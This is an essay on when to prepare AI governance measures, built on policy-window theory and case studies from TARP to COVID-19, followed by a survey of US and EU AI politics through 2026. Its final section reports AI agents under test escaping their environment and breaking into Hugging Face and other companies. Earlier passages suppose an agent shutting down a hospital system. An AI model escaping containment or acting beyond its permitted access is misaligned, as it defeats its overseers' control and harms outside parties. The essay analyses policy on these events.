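# Timing and Preparing AI Governance Measures When Political Windows Shift Quickly

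## Policy windows, warning shots and the problem of timing

AI governance is the use of laws, agencies, technical standards and agreements between companies or states to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most writing on the subject is about what the rules should be. When to have them ready is a separate question, and a difficult one, because political support for an AI measure can appear within weeks of an alarming event and vanish within months. Drafting a workable law takes far longer, and an agency then has to hire people who understand the technology and learn to enforce the rules. A government that starts drafting when the public becomes alarmed may well finish after the public has lost interest.

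Political scientists studied this mismatch long before anyone proposed regulating AI. They use the term "policy window" for a short period when a measure that was politically infeasible can pass.

### Three streams

The standard account comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* examined how issues reached the US federal government's agenda. Kingdon described three streams of activity that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government work out proposals. The politics stream consists of the public mood, election results, pressure from interest groups and the make-up of the government. Major change becomes possible when the three meet. Signé (2026), reviewing this research for the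 Brookings Institution in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, adds that proposals have the best chance when they are thoroughly worked out, technically viable and easy to implement.

Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's booking system while pursuing an unrelated task, giving the problem stream a vivid case. Suppose also that a legislator already has a draft bill requiring developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) to report serious incidents, and that an election has just installed a committee chair who wants to act on technology. The bill could pass within a session. If no bill had been drafted, the same alarm would produce hearings and little else, and even a drafted bill would stall without a chair who wanted to act.

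Legislators can't simply wait for an incident and then write the bill. Attention jumps quickly from issue to issue, as Cairney (2018) explains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, while a proposal for major change takes years or decades to become acceptable. Kingdon called this slow process softening. Somebody floats an idea, others attack and amend it, and the people who would have to vote for it or run it get used to it. Once the window opens, in Kingdon's words, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". People develop solutions first and later find a problem to attach them to, which reverses the textbook order in which officials find a problem and then look for an answer.

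The people who wait for policy windows are called policy entrepreneurs. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, quote Kingdon's definition of them as advocates "for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". A policy entrepreneur invests in a proposal in advance, tells a simple story that makes the problem matter to the officials concerned, and connects the proposal to the problem when those officials have a motive to act. Cairney reports that in a system as large as the US federal government, policy entrepreneurs mostly use opportunities they didn't create, while in a city or a small agency one person can sometimes move all three streams (problems, proposals and politics). Academics and companies can be policy entrepreneurs, as campaigners can. Signé cites research that describes the big technology firms as "super policy entrepreneurs", with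 enough money and infrastructure to influence all three streams together. Preparation also helps those who want weak regulation or none.

The model has exceptions. Some windows open on schedule, and Cairney cites a quantitative study of Canadian politics in which elections were their most frequent source. Softening can also go faster than Kingdon thought, when a government borrows a measure that another country has already tested or when a deep crisis completely discredits the old experts. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the key texts, but only 334 had abstracts stating that they applied the framework. Critics say that those who do apply it often define its terms inconsistently. The framework is more useful for checking what has to be in place than for predicting when a window will open.

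### Why attention comes and goes

Kingdon noticed that a problem usually needs a push before officials take it up, and he called a crisis or disaster that provides the push a focusing event. He also applied the term to a policymaker's personal experience, which Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, considered too broad (Birkland, 2018). Birkland had already proposed a narrower definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) describe in *During Disaster*. Under this definition, a potential focusing event is sudden, fairly rare, harmful or suggestive of future harm, concentrated on a particular place or community, and known to officials and the public at almost the same moment. It is called "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

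Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* and found that most focusing events do change which issues dominate a field, and that interest groups then often fight to widen the issue or contain it. But an event can change the agenda without changing the law. DeLeo and colleagues point out that school shootings seize attention but seldom lead to new policy, partly because each side in a bitter dispute fills the debate with its own account of the problem. They also cite research in which single events tended not to open a policy window, while experience built up over several events did. Much depends on what existed before the event, and Signé lists public interest in the field, clarity about what caused the harm, and organised groups ready to mobilise.

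In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs proposed the issue-attention cycle, in which the public makes an "alarmed discovery" of a problem and then loses interest as the costs of solving it become plain. Downs is more pessimistic than Birkland, who allows that an event can leave lasting institutions behind. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, for example, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

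Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, published in 1993, tries to explain why most policy hardly changes for years and then changes a great deal. It holds that a settled group of actors often has a "policy monopoly", controlling both how people understand an issue and which institutions deal with it. Policy changes rapidly when outsiders break that monopoly, which a disaster or a court ruling may help them do. The theory therefore covers a wider range of shocks than Birkland's and puts more weight on who already controls the issue.

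The Overton window is easy to confuse with Kingdon's policy window, which is a period when a measure can pass. Named after Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, an American think tank, the Overton window is the range of policies that a politician can recommend without seeming too extreme. That range usually shifts slowly, along with social norms, and a measure can stay well within it for ten years without getting a chance to pass.

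### An early application to AI

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applied Kingdon's model to American AI policy from before ChatGPT made the subject popular. He studied 63 strategy documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages in all, that the federal government had posted on its AI website. He coded each paragraph for the problems, solutions, focusing events and statistics it mentioned, then sorted most of these codes into "traditional" concerns, such as economic growth, military rivalry and technical progress, and "transformative" ones, meaning social and ethical harm.

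Nearly 96% of the focusing events were traditional. Only 10 documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, although the press had already covered biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests and crashes of self-driving cars. Ethics appeared in almost all the documents (57, compared with 59 for innovation), but it was the leading theme in only 12, while innovation led in 40. Over half of all mentions of solutions concerned cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and workforce training.

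Schiff tentatively offers an explanation based on Kingdon's model, in which proposals survive in the policy stream if they look technically feasible and fit the values of the officials who would adopt them. Privacy seemed to have engineering fixes, whereas inequality had none that those officials would accept. In a 2019 document, the Commerce Department and its standards institute recorded broad agreement that ethics should inform AI standards but doubted that anyone yet knew how to do this. On this reading, there was already concern about ethics but no finished proposal for officials to adopt.

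The study provides only limited evidence. One person did all the coding, using a looser definition of focusing event than Birkland's. The documents come mostly from executive agencies, which may be less inclined than legislators to dwell on scandals. They are good evidence of what officials chose to write down, but weaker evidence of what Congress would have passed if someone had introduced a bill.

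### Warning shots and risk awareness moments

Researchers concerned with extreme risks from AI use the term "warning shot" for an AI incident or finding that reveals a serious danger without causing irreversible catastrophe. Several of the incidents of 2026 are candidates. A warning shot need not be a focusing event, since a laboratory test can qualify even if it harms nobody and only specialists hear of it. An event can also cause an uproar but reveal little about larger dangers. IAPP's *AI risks are here*, a trade article on which "shock event" governments could not ignore, discusses harms including addictive design and abusive deepfakes, and in it Gill Whitehead of Oxford points to society's very low tolerance for harm to children. The AI event that finally prompts a legislature to act may have little to do with the danger that most worries safety researchers.

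Evidence of danger may also arrive too gradually to shock anyone. DeLeo and colleagues contrast sudden disasters with problems that people come to recognize as statistics accumulate, and they place COVID-19 closer to the second kind. A run of slightly worse test results from successive AI models would follow a similar pattern. DeLeo and colleagues don't draw a sharp line between the two kinds, however, because bad numbers that accumulate fast enough can push a problem onto the agenda much as a disaster does.

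In *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (2023), Oliver Guest of the research organisation Rethink Priorities defines a risk awareness moment as a point after which concern among the relevant audiences is so high that "extreme measures to reduce these risks become possible, though not inevitable". The definition does not depend on a particular trigger, which might be an AI failure or a book. The relevant audience varies with the measure. An agreement between laboratories might need only their leaders to be worried, while national regulation needs concern among people in government and perhaps the public as well.

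Guest acknowledges that the post is a quick sketch, but it makes two points relevant to timing. First, a risk awareness moment isn't enough to produce good policy, because people who grasp how dangerous advanced AI is may also grasp how lucrative or life-extending it could be, and states that agree about the danger may still not trust each other to keep an agreement. Second, there may be little time left to act. If everybody becomes alarmed only when an AI system is powerful enough to cause a large disaster, a system capable of a far worse one may not be many years away. AI might also advance so fast that some audiences never have a risk awareness moment.

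### Changing technology and missing knowledge

Political attention fades quickly in every field. With a new technology, governments also face the pacing problem, which means that the technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. A rule tailored to one generation of AI models may take effect after developers have moved on to another.

The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, is about knowledge. While a technology is young, society can still redirect it easily but doesn't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, firms and customers depend on the technology, and changing course is expensive. A legislature that could pass laws overnight would largely escape the pacing problem but would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it wouldn't know which law to pass.

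Policy windows open regardless of either difficulty. Lawmakers have the power to act in an early window but know little about what they are regulating, while a later one comes with better evidence and a technology that is harder to change. People therefore disagree about whether to use an early window, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as "acting".

### Preparing, enacting and taking effect

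People debating whether it is too soon to regulate AI tend to treat three decisions as one: when to prepare a measure, when to enact it, and when it should take effect.

Preparing the incident-reporting bill means defining a serious incident, testing the definition on real cases, choosing an agency, estimating the cost and finding sponsors. Enacting it means winning a vote, which usually requires a policy window. The bill takes effect when developers have to file reports and somebody competent reads them. A person who thinks it is too early to bind developers can consistently want the bill drafted now. Another can want it enacted this year with duties that start later, or only when models cross a stated capability threshold.

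Policy scholars make similar distinctions. Signé treats adoption and implementation as separate phases, often with a gap between what a government adopts and what it achieves. In work he reviews, Nicole Herweg and colleagues divide the process leading to adoption into an agenda window, in which a problem is matched with a proposal, and a decision window, in which supporters must assemble the votes and get past anyone with a veto. In a later revision of that model, the agenda window produces only a commitment to act, and bargaining over the substance comes afterward.

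A hypothetical example shows why the separation matters. Suppose drafting a law takes twelve months, passing it takes six and setting up the agency takes eighteen, and the window stays open for nine months. A government that starts from nothing is still drafting when the window closes, so it gets no law. A government with a finished draft passes the law in month six and has a working system in month 24. Its lead time, the delay between the opening of the window and the day the measure works in practice, is 24 months. If it had also hired the core staff and built the reporting system in advance, cutting the set-up to six months, the lead time would be twelve months.

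A law only has to be passed while the policy window is open. Implementation comes later, when political conditions may have changed, and opponents can use those months to delay the law or deny it funding. Vague laws are especially vulnerable. Cairney writes that enthusiasm was high for British "prevention" policy, which aimed to shift public services towards earlier intervention in people's lives, but that the solution often proved too vague to put into practice. Detailed measures can also be poorly implemented. Most countries agreed to one package of measures under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, but implementation has been highly uneven and, in some countries, almost non-existent.

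## What past crises show about preparation

Kingdon's model implies that a finished proposal beats a hurried one. People who want AI advocates to prepare for a crisis often claim more than that. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the pseudonymous writer gabsherm argues that the content of crisis legislation is "determined almost entirely by proposals that were already written", along with relationships already built and people already trusted. gabsherm cites three American laws as evidence: the bank rescue of 2008, the cyber incident-reporting law of 2022 and the PATRIOT Act of 2001. If the claim is right, most of the useful work on an AI law happens before the public is alarmed, so the claim is worth checking against the dates.

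### The bank rescue of 2008

Treasury officials wrote a contingency memo in the spring of 2008. The three-page proposal for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a $700 billion fund to rescue American banks, dates from September, the week that Lehman Brothers failed. Swagel (2009), who co-wrote the memo as a Treasury official, describes both. In discussing TARP, gabsherm conflates the two documents, claiming that Congress built the program largely around a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis.

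The memo followed the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns over the weekend of 14 March 2008. Until then the Treasury had urged banks to raise capital but hadn't contemplated spending public money on them. Swagel and his colleague Neel Kashkari listed what the government could do in another emergency. They revised the list more than a dozen times in March and April after discussions around the Treasury and with the Federal Reserve. According to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson took both men to present the plan to Fed chairman Ben Bernanke in April.

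The two officials saw four options. The government could buy bad mortgage assets from banks, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages into loans it guaranteed. They had in mind a $500 billion fund, at a time when one outside estimate put American institutions' losses on mortgage securities at $250 billion.

Every option needed Congress's approval, and the Treasury didn't ask for it. The economy was still growing, and Swagel writes that it was "unimaginable" that Congress would hand the Treasury secretary such a fund. Jester, Nason and Norton, who helped design the eventual rescue, recall in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) that officials also worried a refusal might bring on the collapse they feared. Officials therefore couldn't propose their plan until Paulson and Bernanke could tell Congress that the financial system was about to fail, and Swagel writes that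 by then it "could well be too late."

Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September and the Fed rescued the insurer AIG the next day. On the evening of the 18th, Paulson and Bernanke warned congressional leaders. On the 20th the Treasury sent its three pages, asking for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets over two years and for a clause that put the secretary's decisions beyond the reach of any court. (Jester and colleagues date the request to the 18th, but Swagel separates the meeting from the sending, and his version is the more detailed.)

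The House voted the bill down on 29 September by 228 to 205, and the S&P 500 fell almost 9% that day. Four days later it passed an amended version by 263 to 171. The Treasury still got broad authority over $700 billion, but Congress held back half of the money until a later vote and put the Government Accountability Office, a new inspector general and a congressional panel in charge of oversight. It also restricted executive pay and gave taxpayers warrants (rights to buy shares) in the firms they helped. Members of Congress and their staff settled these terms in under two weeks.

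Then the Treasury changed its plan for the money. Banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities, and advisers thought even a small test auction would have to wait until December. On 13 October, ten days after the vote, officials instead presented the banks with a programme to invest $250 billion in their shares. They could do this because the law's final text also defined "troubled assets" to include any financial instrument that the secretary, after consulting the Fed chairman, judged it necessary to buy for financial stability.

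Buying stakes in banks had been one of the four options in April, and Paulson had disliked it. The spring work mattered because it gave officials a short list they had already debated, which is probably why they could switch so fast. But they dropped the option they had asked Congress to fund, and they worked out the terms of the replacement after the law had passed. Their first idea, matching whatever private investors put in, failed because hardly any bank could raise private money that month. "Determined almost entirely" is too strong, because the law's oversight came from Congress and its main use came from a change of plan.

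A less famous law from the same summer fits the claim better. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies with implicit government backing, came under severe pressure in July 2008. The administration had long wanted stronger powers over them, including the power to put them into conservatorship (government control). On 13 July, Paulson asked for those powers and for permission to invest in the companies. Congress agreed by 30 July, and on 7 September the government put both companies into conservatorship. Swagel says nobody had expected to use that power so soon.

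A weak measure, Hope for Homeowners, also passed during the window as part of the same law. The Congressional Budget Office expected this refinancing scheme to help about 400,000 borrowers. Lenders had told Treasury officials that they wouldn't reduce what borrowers owed, so the officials expected almost nobody to use the scheme, and few borrowers did.

### Solarium, SolarWinds and the 2022 law

Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to recommend how the United States should defend itself against cyberattacks. Its members included members of Congress, officials and people from business. Its March 2020 report opens with an imagined scene after a disaster, in which somebody drafting a law despairs that "we're too late", and then makes more than 75 recommendations.

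SiliconANGLE's *Coronavirus pandemic delays urgently needed action on US cybersecurity* (2020) listed the report among the events people had overlooked because of COVID-19. A crisis in one field can draw attention away from a carefully prepared proposal in another.

In December 2020, news broke that hackers had entered American agencies and companies through a tampered update to SolarWinds software. FCW (2020), a magazine for federal technology managers, had already published a list of cyber measures that August that included passing "a national cyber incident reporting law", which would make victims report such attacks. After President Biden took office, the conservative Heritage Foundation called the commission's proposals, which included incident reporting for critical infrastructure, a "commendable starting point" for legislation. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical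 Infrastructure Act in March 2022.

Here the documents show that a proposal was circulating before the shock, so this case supports preparation better than TARP does. gabsherm writes that the act drew heavily on the commission's work and that the government carried out roughly 80% of the recommendations within five years, but cites no source for either claim.

SolarWinds' contribution is harder to judge. The act came fifteen months after news of the hack, and in May 2021, between the two, a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the American east coast. This looks more like the build-up of several events that DeLeo and colleagues describe than a single focusing event. The lead time was also long. The act left the details of reporting to the federal cybersecurity agency, which proposed rules only in April 2024, four years after the commission reported.

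### The PATRIOT Act and the cost of speed

President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the 11 September attacks. According to gabsherm, its core was existing surveillance proposals for which there had not been enough political will. Much of this is true. The Clinton administration had asked for wider wiretapping powers after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, but Congress left much of what it wanted out of the law it passed in 1996.

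The Patriot Act may show that preparation works, but it also shows the risk of passing a prepared text quickly. Officials rushed the act through in six weeks. From 2006, the National Security Agency relied on section 215, which let investigators demand business records, to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Many of the act's supporters said they hadn't intended this. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the section had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection the next month.

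In AI policy, the people with a draft ready may well work for industry. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists and hundreds of millions of dollars in political spending. An AI shock could produce the law that safety advocates have drafted, but it could just as easily speed up a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws.

Opinion on TARP is more divided. Jester and colleagues believe that the bank investments largely worked and earned taxpayers an overall profit, though they concede that the policy quickly became unpopular. Six months after the vote, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), one of the bodies Congress created to oversee the fund, was still asking what the Treasury's strategy was. McKinley (2014), in *Run, Run, Run*, questioned whether the panic over runs on financial institutions had been justified.

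Swagel, who had helped to write the plan, thinks the way officials proposed TARP must have contributed to the sudden stop in spending that autumn. The country's two most senior economic officials had to say in public that disaster was close, because Congress would not have acted otherwise, and voters then watched the House reject the remedy. He adds that the freeze would probably have come anyway. Gordon and Muller (2010), in *Avoiding Eight-Alarm Fires in the Political Economy of Systemic Risk Management*, concluded from the same events that the government needs a standing authority for emergency funding. With that authority already in place, officials would not have to frighten the public to get it.

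### When shocks lead to international agreements

A national legislature can pass a law in two weeks if its members are scared enough. International agreements require governments that distrust each other to fear the same thing, and past attempts to reach them quickly have been less successful.

The response to Chernobyl is the best case for optimism. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and by 26 September states had adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One requires states to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets terms for requesting and giving help. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, write that Cold War tension had previously blocked such binding commitments. They attribute the success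 partly to the IAEA, which gave governments somewhere to negotiate, and partly to a cross-border danger to life that was impossible to ignore.

Five months is very fast for a treaty, but the negotiators could build on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had issued on both subjects in the two years before the accident. The accident led to much less progress where governments had done less groundwork and had more to lose. They didn't adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear plants themselves until 1994.

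Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only after a crisis. From desk research and interviews with experts, they identify four factors that decide whether a crisis leads to lasting rules:

- **Framing:** whether people see the event as an isolated failure or as a shared threat that calls for an exceptional response.
- **Legitimate authority:** whether somebody whom others trust can take decisions quickly.
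- **Existing pathways:** whether there are already legal mandates, forums or emergency procedures through which to act.
- **Aligned incentives:** whether enough of the powerful actors go on wanting the reform once the emergency is over.

The financial crisis largely met all four conditions. Every major economy was suffering at the same time, regulators understood how the contagion spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. Governments turned an existing committee of regulators, the Financial Stability Forum, into the stronger Financial Stability Board, and agreed on the Basel III rules for how much capital banks must hold. Poorer countries that the crisis had also hurt got little say in these reforms.

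WannaCry, a smaller crisis, shows that a ready-made solution doesn't help people who haven't put it in place. In May 2017 this ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and cost the service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations, including the NHS, hadn't fully installed it. Some trusts shut down their own systems because central advice hadn't reached them in time.

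The WannaCry attack led Britain to centralise its response to cyber crises, and the recently founded National Cyber Security Centre had enough technical credibility to coordinate it. The attack changed very little internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. Wilkinson and colleagues credit WannaCry with helping to clarify that states must not attack hospitals and other critical infrastructure. But a United Nations expert group had already developed norms for state behaviour in cyberspace by 2015, so the attack can at most have reinforced them.

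COVID-19 was a huge shock, but governments still failed to agree on strong international rules. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020 and issued plans and reports, but governments were free to ignore them. Governments argued over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. The Pandemic Agreement that health ministers later adopted is vague or non-binding on the issues that had caused the most trouble, such as fair access to vaccines and money for preparedness.

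The four factors describe these cases well, but it isn't clear that anyone could have used them to predict the outcomes. The World Health Organization was an existing pathway in January 2020, and it followed its emergency procedure. It is easy to call it too weak in hindsight. The paper's list also changes. By the end, Wilkinson and colleagues say the most promising crises harm all the major powers equally and occur in fields where people already respect technical experts. These conditions are sensible, but the paper seems to have drawn them from two of its three cases, the financial crisis and WannaCry, which leaves only COVID-19 as a test.

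Ben Norman reviewed shocks from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident to COVID-19 and arrived at a similar list. He found that five conditions tend to hold when an event leads to international agreement: institutions with the capacity to act, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political incentives, and a ready-made solution. The ready-made solution is the only one that advocates can produce largely by themselves. They can slowly help build institutions, but they have almost no control over who is harmed or whether the cause is obvious.

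AI does badly on most of the five conditions. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the United States preferred to shield its AI industry from regulation and that China could not accept inspections that gave outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems fail, so it is hard for outsiders to establish a clear cause. Harm that crosses borders is the one condition an AI disaster might easily meet.

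### How much the cases prove

People picked all of these cases after the fact, which weakens them as evidence. Someone who starts from a famous law will nearly always find an earlier memo that resembles it, because officials and think tanks write so many. To learn how much preparation helps, a researcher would have to start from the memos, including the unsuccessful ones, and count how many became law after a shock and how many became law without one.

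The bank rescue provides an example of the missing cases. On 31 March 2008, two weeks after Bear Stearns collapsed, the Treasury published a blueprint for reshaping American financial regulation, which it had been working on since the previous year. The blueprint had serious official backing, and the largest policy window in a generation opened less than six months later. Swagel recalls that in September everyone at the Treasury knew this was not the time to propose fundamental reform. They only checked that their emergency measures didn't contradict the blueprint. In a crisis, policymakers want measures that seem likely to stop it, so a well-prepared plan for something else may have to wait.

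The Solarium Commission comes closest to a proper count, since it published its whole list of recommendations in advance. If the 80% figure is right, that success rate is impressive. But Congress had chartered the commission, and members of Congress sat on it and could introduce the bills themselves.

The biggest problem for outside advocates who want to learn from these laws is that the proposals came from inside government. Treasury officials wrote the TARP request, a congressional commission recommended incident reporting, and the executive branch had been pressing for many of the PATRIOT Act's powers. Having a draft ready may have made these measures pass, but it may also be that powerful people tend to have drafts ready and tend to get their way. In that case, a campaign group that writes an equally good draft shouldn't expect the same result. In the post, gabsherm rightly acknowledges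 that all three laws came out of relationships inside government, and that very little work exists on how outsiders can influence policy at such moments.

Most of the detailed testimony also comes from participants. Swagel, Jester, Nason and Norton had reputations to protect, but they are quite frank about their mistakes, and their accounts of the order of events are hard to replace.

A weaker version of the claim still holds. In every case that produced rules quickly, officials used options, powers or forums they already had and invented little beyond the details. Those details can matter a great deal, as the switch from buying assets to buying shares shows. But none of these crises left time to build an institution from nothing, and COVID-19 shows how badly things can go when the existing institution can't make governments cooperate.

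### The case against counting on a warning shot

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues against relying on a warning shot, an incident that some people in AI safety expect will finally make governments listen. People who haven't already heard why advanced AI might be dangerous will see a software fault, a careless company or a clever criminal, and won't connect the incident with any broader danger. Advocates who wait for a disaster to make their argument will find that their audience doesn't understand it.

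Bear Stearns is good evidence for her. Its collapse was a very clear warning, six months before the full crisis. Specialists at the Treasury read it correctly and started on their contingency plan, but Congress was still so far from acting that they didn't dare to ask. Swagel says many people in Washington didn't understand at first that the Fed had lent against $29 billion in doubtful assets on terms that left it bearing the losses. Markets then calmed down for a few months, and even the Treasury thought things were improving.

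There are further reasons to expect an AI warning shot to prompt less useful action than hoped. Businesses may depend so heavily on the system that caused the harm that switching it off looks worse than patching it. The developers best placed to discover a danger also have the most to lose from announcing it. A government that takes the warning seriously may still respond badly. Proof that a powerful AI system had nearly escaped control might persuade one country to negotiate and another to speed up its own programme in greater secrecy.

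One reply is that Elmore objects to waiting, which hardly anyone who writes about preparation recommends. If the public needs to understand the danger beforehand, then explaining it is part of the preparation, just as drafting the bill is. This seems right, but a group with ten staff can't do everything and still has to choose where to put its effort. Elmore's view supports working on persuading the public now, while the case studies by Wilkinson and colleagues support working on institutions, agreements and channels between experts.

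The autumn of 2008 also suggests that legislators can act without much public understanding if people they trust tell them they must. Swagel remembers how hard it was, even in early October, to explain why trouble in credit markets mattered outside Manhattan. Congress passed the TARP bill anyway, on the word of Paulson and Bernanke. That may be the strongest argument for having credible experts inside government before an AI crisis, though the anger TARP left behind is a warning against acting without public consent.

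There may also be no warning shot if the danger grows too gradually to alarm anyone. The best-known evidence comes from climate research. In a series of large experiments, Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed some participants a gradual temperature record and others a record of whether a lake had frozen each winter. The two records showed equivalent trends, but participants who saw the lake record judged the impact of climate change to be greater. The loss of winter ice looks like a break with the past, which is harder to see in a slowly rising temperature line.

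These experiments are better evidence about how to present a slow change than about how quickly alarm fades. Writers on AI cite them as proof that people reset their sense of what is normal every few years. Dubey does say that people do this, but the experiments didn't follow anyone for years. A stronger reaction to a chart also doesn't by itself produce a vote in Congress.

They do suggest a partial answer to the frog problem. A government institute could report whether a model can carry out a complete cyberattack without human help, rather than report another small rise on a benchmark. It could publish its findings in one prominent report every six months, so that the change since the last one is easy to see. Somebody would have to choose the test before the models passed it, or critics would fairly suspect that it had been chosen to cause a scare. Clear reporting might still not lead governments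 to do enough. Climate change has had decades of clear figures and many disasters, but Wilkinson and colleagues judge that governments' commitments still don't match the size of the problem.

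## How political attention to AI has risen and fallen since 2022

Frontier models have alarmed governments twice since 2022, first in 2023 and again in the summer of 2026. In between, most governments worried more about falling behind in an economic race. The first alarm led to one major law, in Europe. By 4 December 2026, the second had not led to a US federal law on frontier model safety, although Congress had plenty of drafts and most voters wanted new rules. This counts against the view that a ready proposal is the main thing missing when a political window opens.

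### ChatGPT and the rules of 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was an unusual focusing event because it was a product launch rather than a disaster. Millions of people could suddenly see for themselves what the technology did. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

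The letters gave legislators little to vote on. Nobody had worked out how to verify a six-month pause, and the extinction statement proposed no measures. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in May that a new agency should license the most capable models, Congress had no licensing bill close to a vote.

The executive branch moved faster than Congress because it could act without new legislation. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later, Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain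 and the United States also announced institutes to test models.

Only the EU passed a binding law that covered such models, and it could do so because it already had a bill in progress. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by use, with strict duties for uses such as hiring, and hardly touched general-purpose models, which can be used for almost anything. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for those models. France, Germany and Italy objected in November and wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead, which put the deal in doubt. In December negotiators agreed that every provider of a general-purpose model would have to document it, and that providers of the most powerful ones would also have to test for serious risks and report serious incidents.

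The agreement came 32 months after the Commission's proposal. If the Commission had started from scratch in spring 2023 and the process had taken as long, the talks would still have been going on in late 2025, when the political mood had changed. The actual negotiators also had a deadline, because European elections were due in June 2024. Even so, the duties on general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release.

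In the US Senate, Chuck Schumer formed a bipartisan working group and invited technology executives to a series of meetings. The group's 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and building safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. About eighteen months after ChatGPT came out, the senators had recommendations but no bill. In November 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper said, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything."

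### The turn towards competitiveness

In 2024 and 2025 politicians remained interested in AI but lost interest in its dangers, or at least in the dangers of frontier models. President Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after he returned to office in January 2025. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, and American technology shares fell sharply. The release drew attention to rivalry with China, one of the "traditional" concerns that Schiff found throughout the federal documents of 2016 to 2020.

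The AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley, met in Paris in February 2025. The hosts wanted to talk about investment and wider access to AI. Vice President JD Vance warned European governments against heavy regulation, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration.

The risks that worried people at Bletchley remained, but the White House now saw slow American progress as the problem to fix. In Kingdon's terms, officials had replaced one problem with another. Trump held the same view in September 2026, when he told technology executives, "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser" (quoted in McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

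Concern about children went the other way. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 for a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or emotional support. Parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after long use of chatbots attended the session, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced the bill the previous autumn. They also had a bill to set up federal testing of advanced AI systems, but five months later they were still asking for a vote on it.

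Even the popular bill moved slowly. The committee narrowed its age checks before approving it, and the full Senate had no vote scheduled.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July, and on 30 July Anthropic admitted that its own models had hacked three companies during tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives these dates and shows that the Trump administration was already working on AI security. Trump had issued an executive order on it in June, and his officials were negotiating voluntary standards with AI companies. On 14 July, the White House had announced a clearinghouse for software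 flaws discovered by AI.

Members of Congress reacted within days. On 21 July, Democratic Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models before deployment and reporting incidents voluntarily. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a way to shut those systems down.

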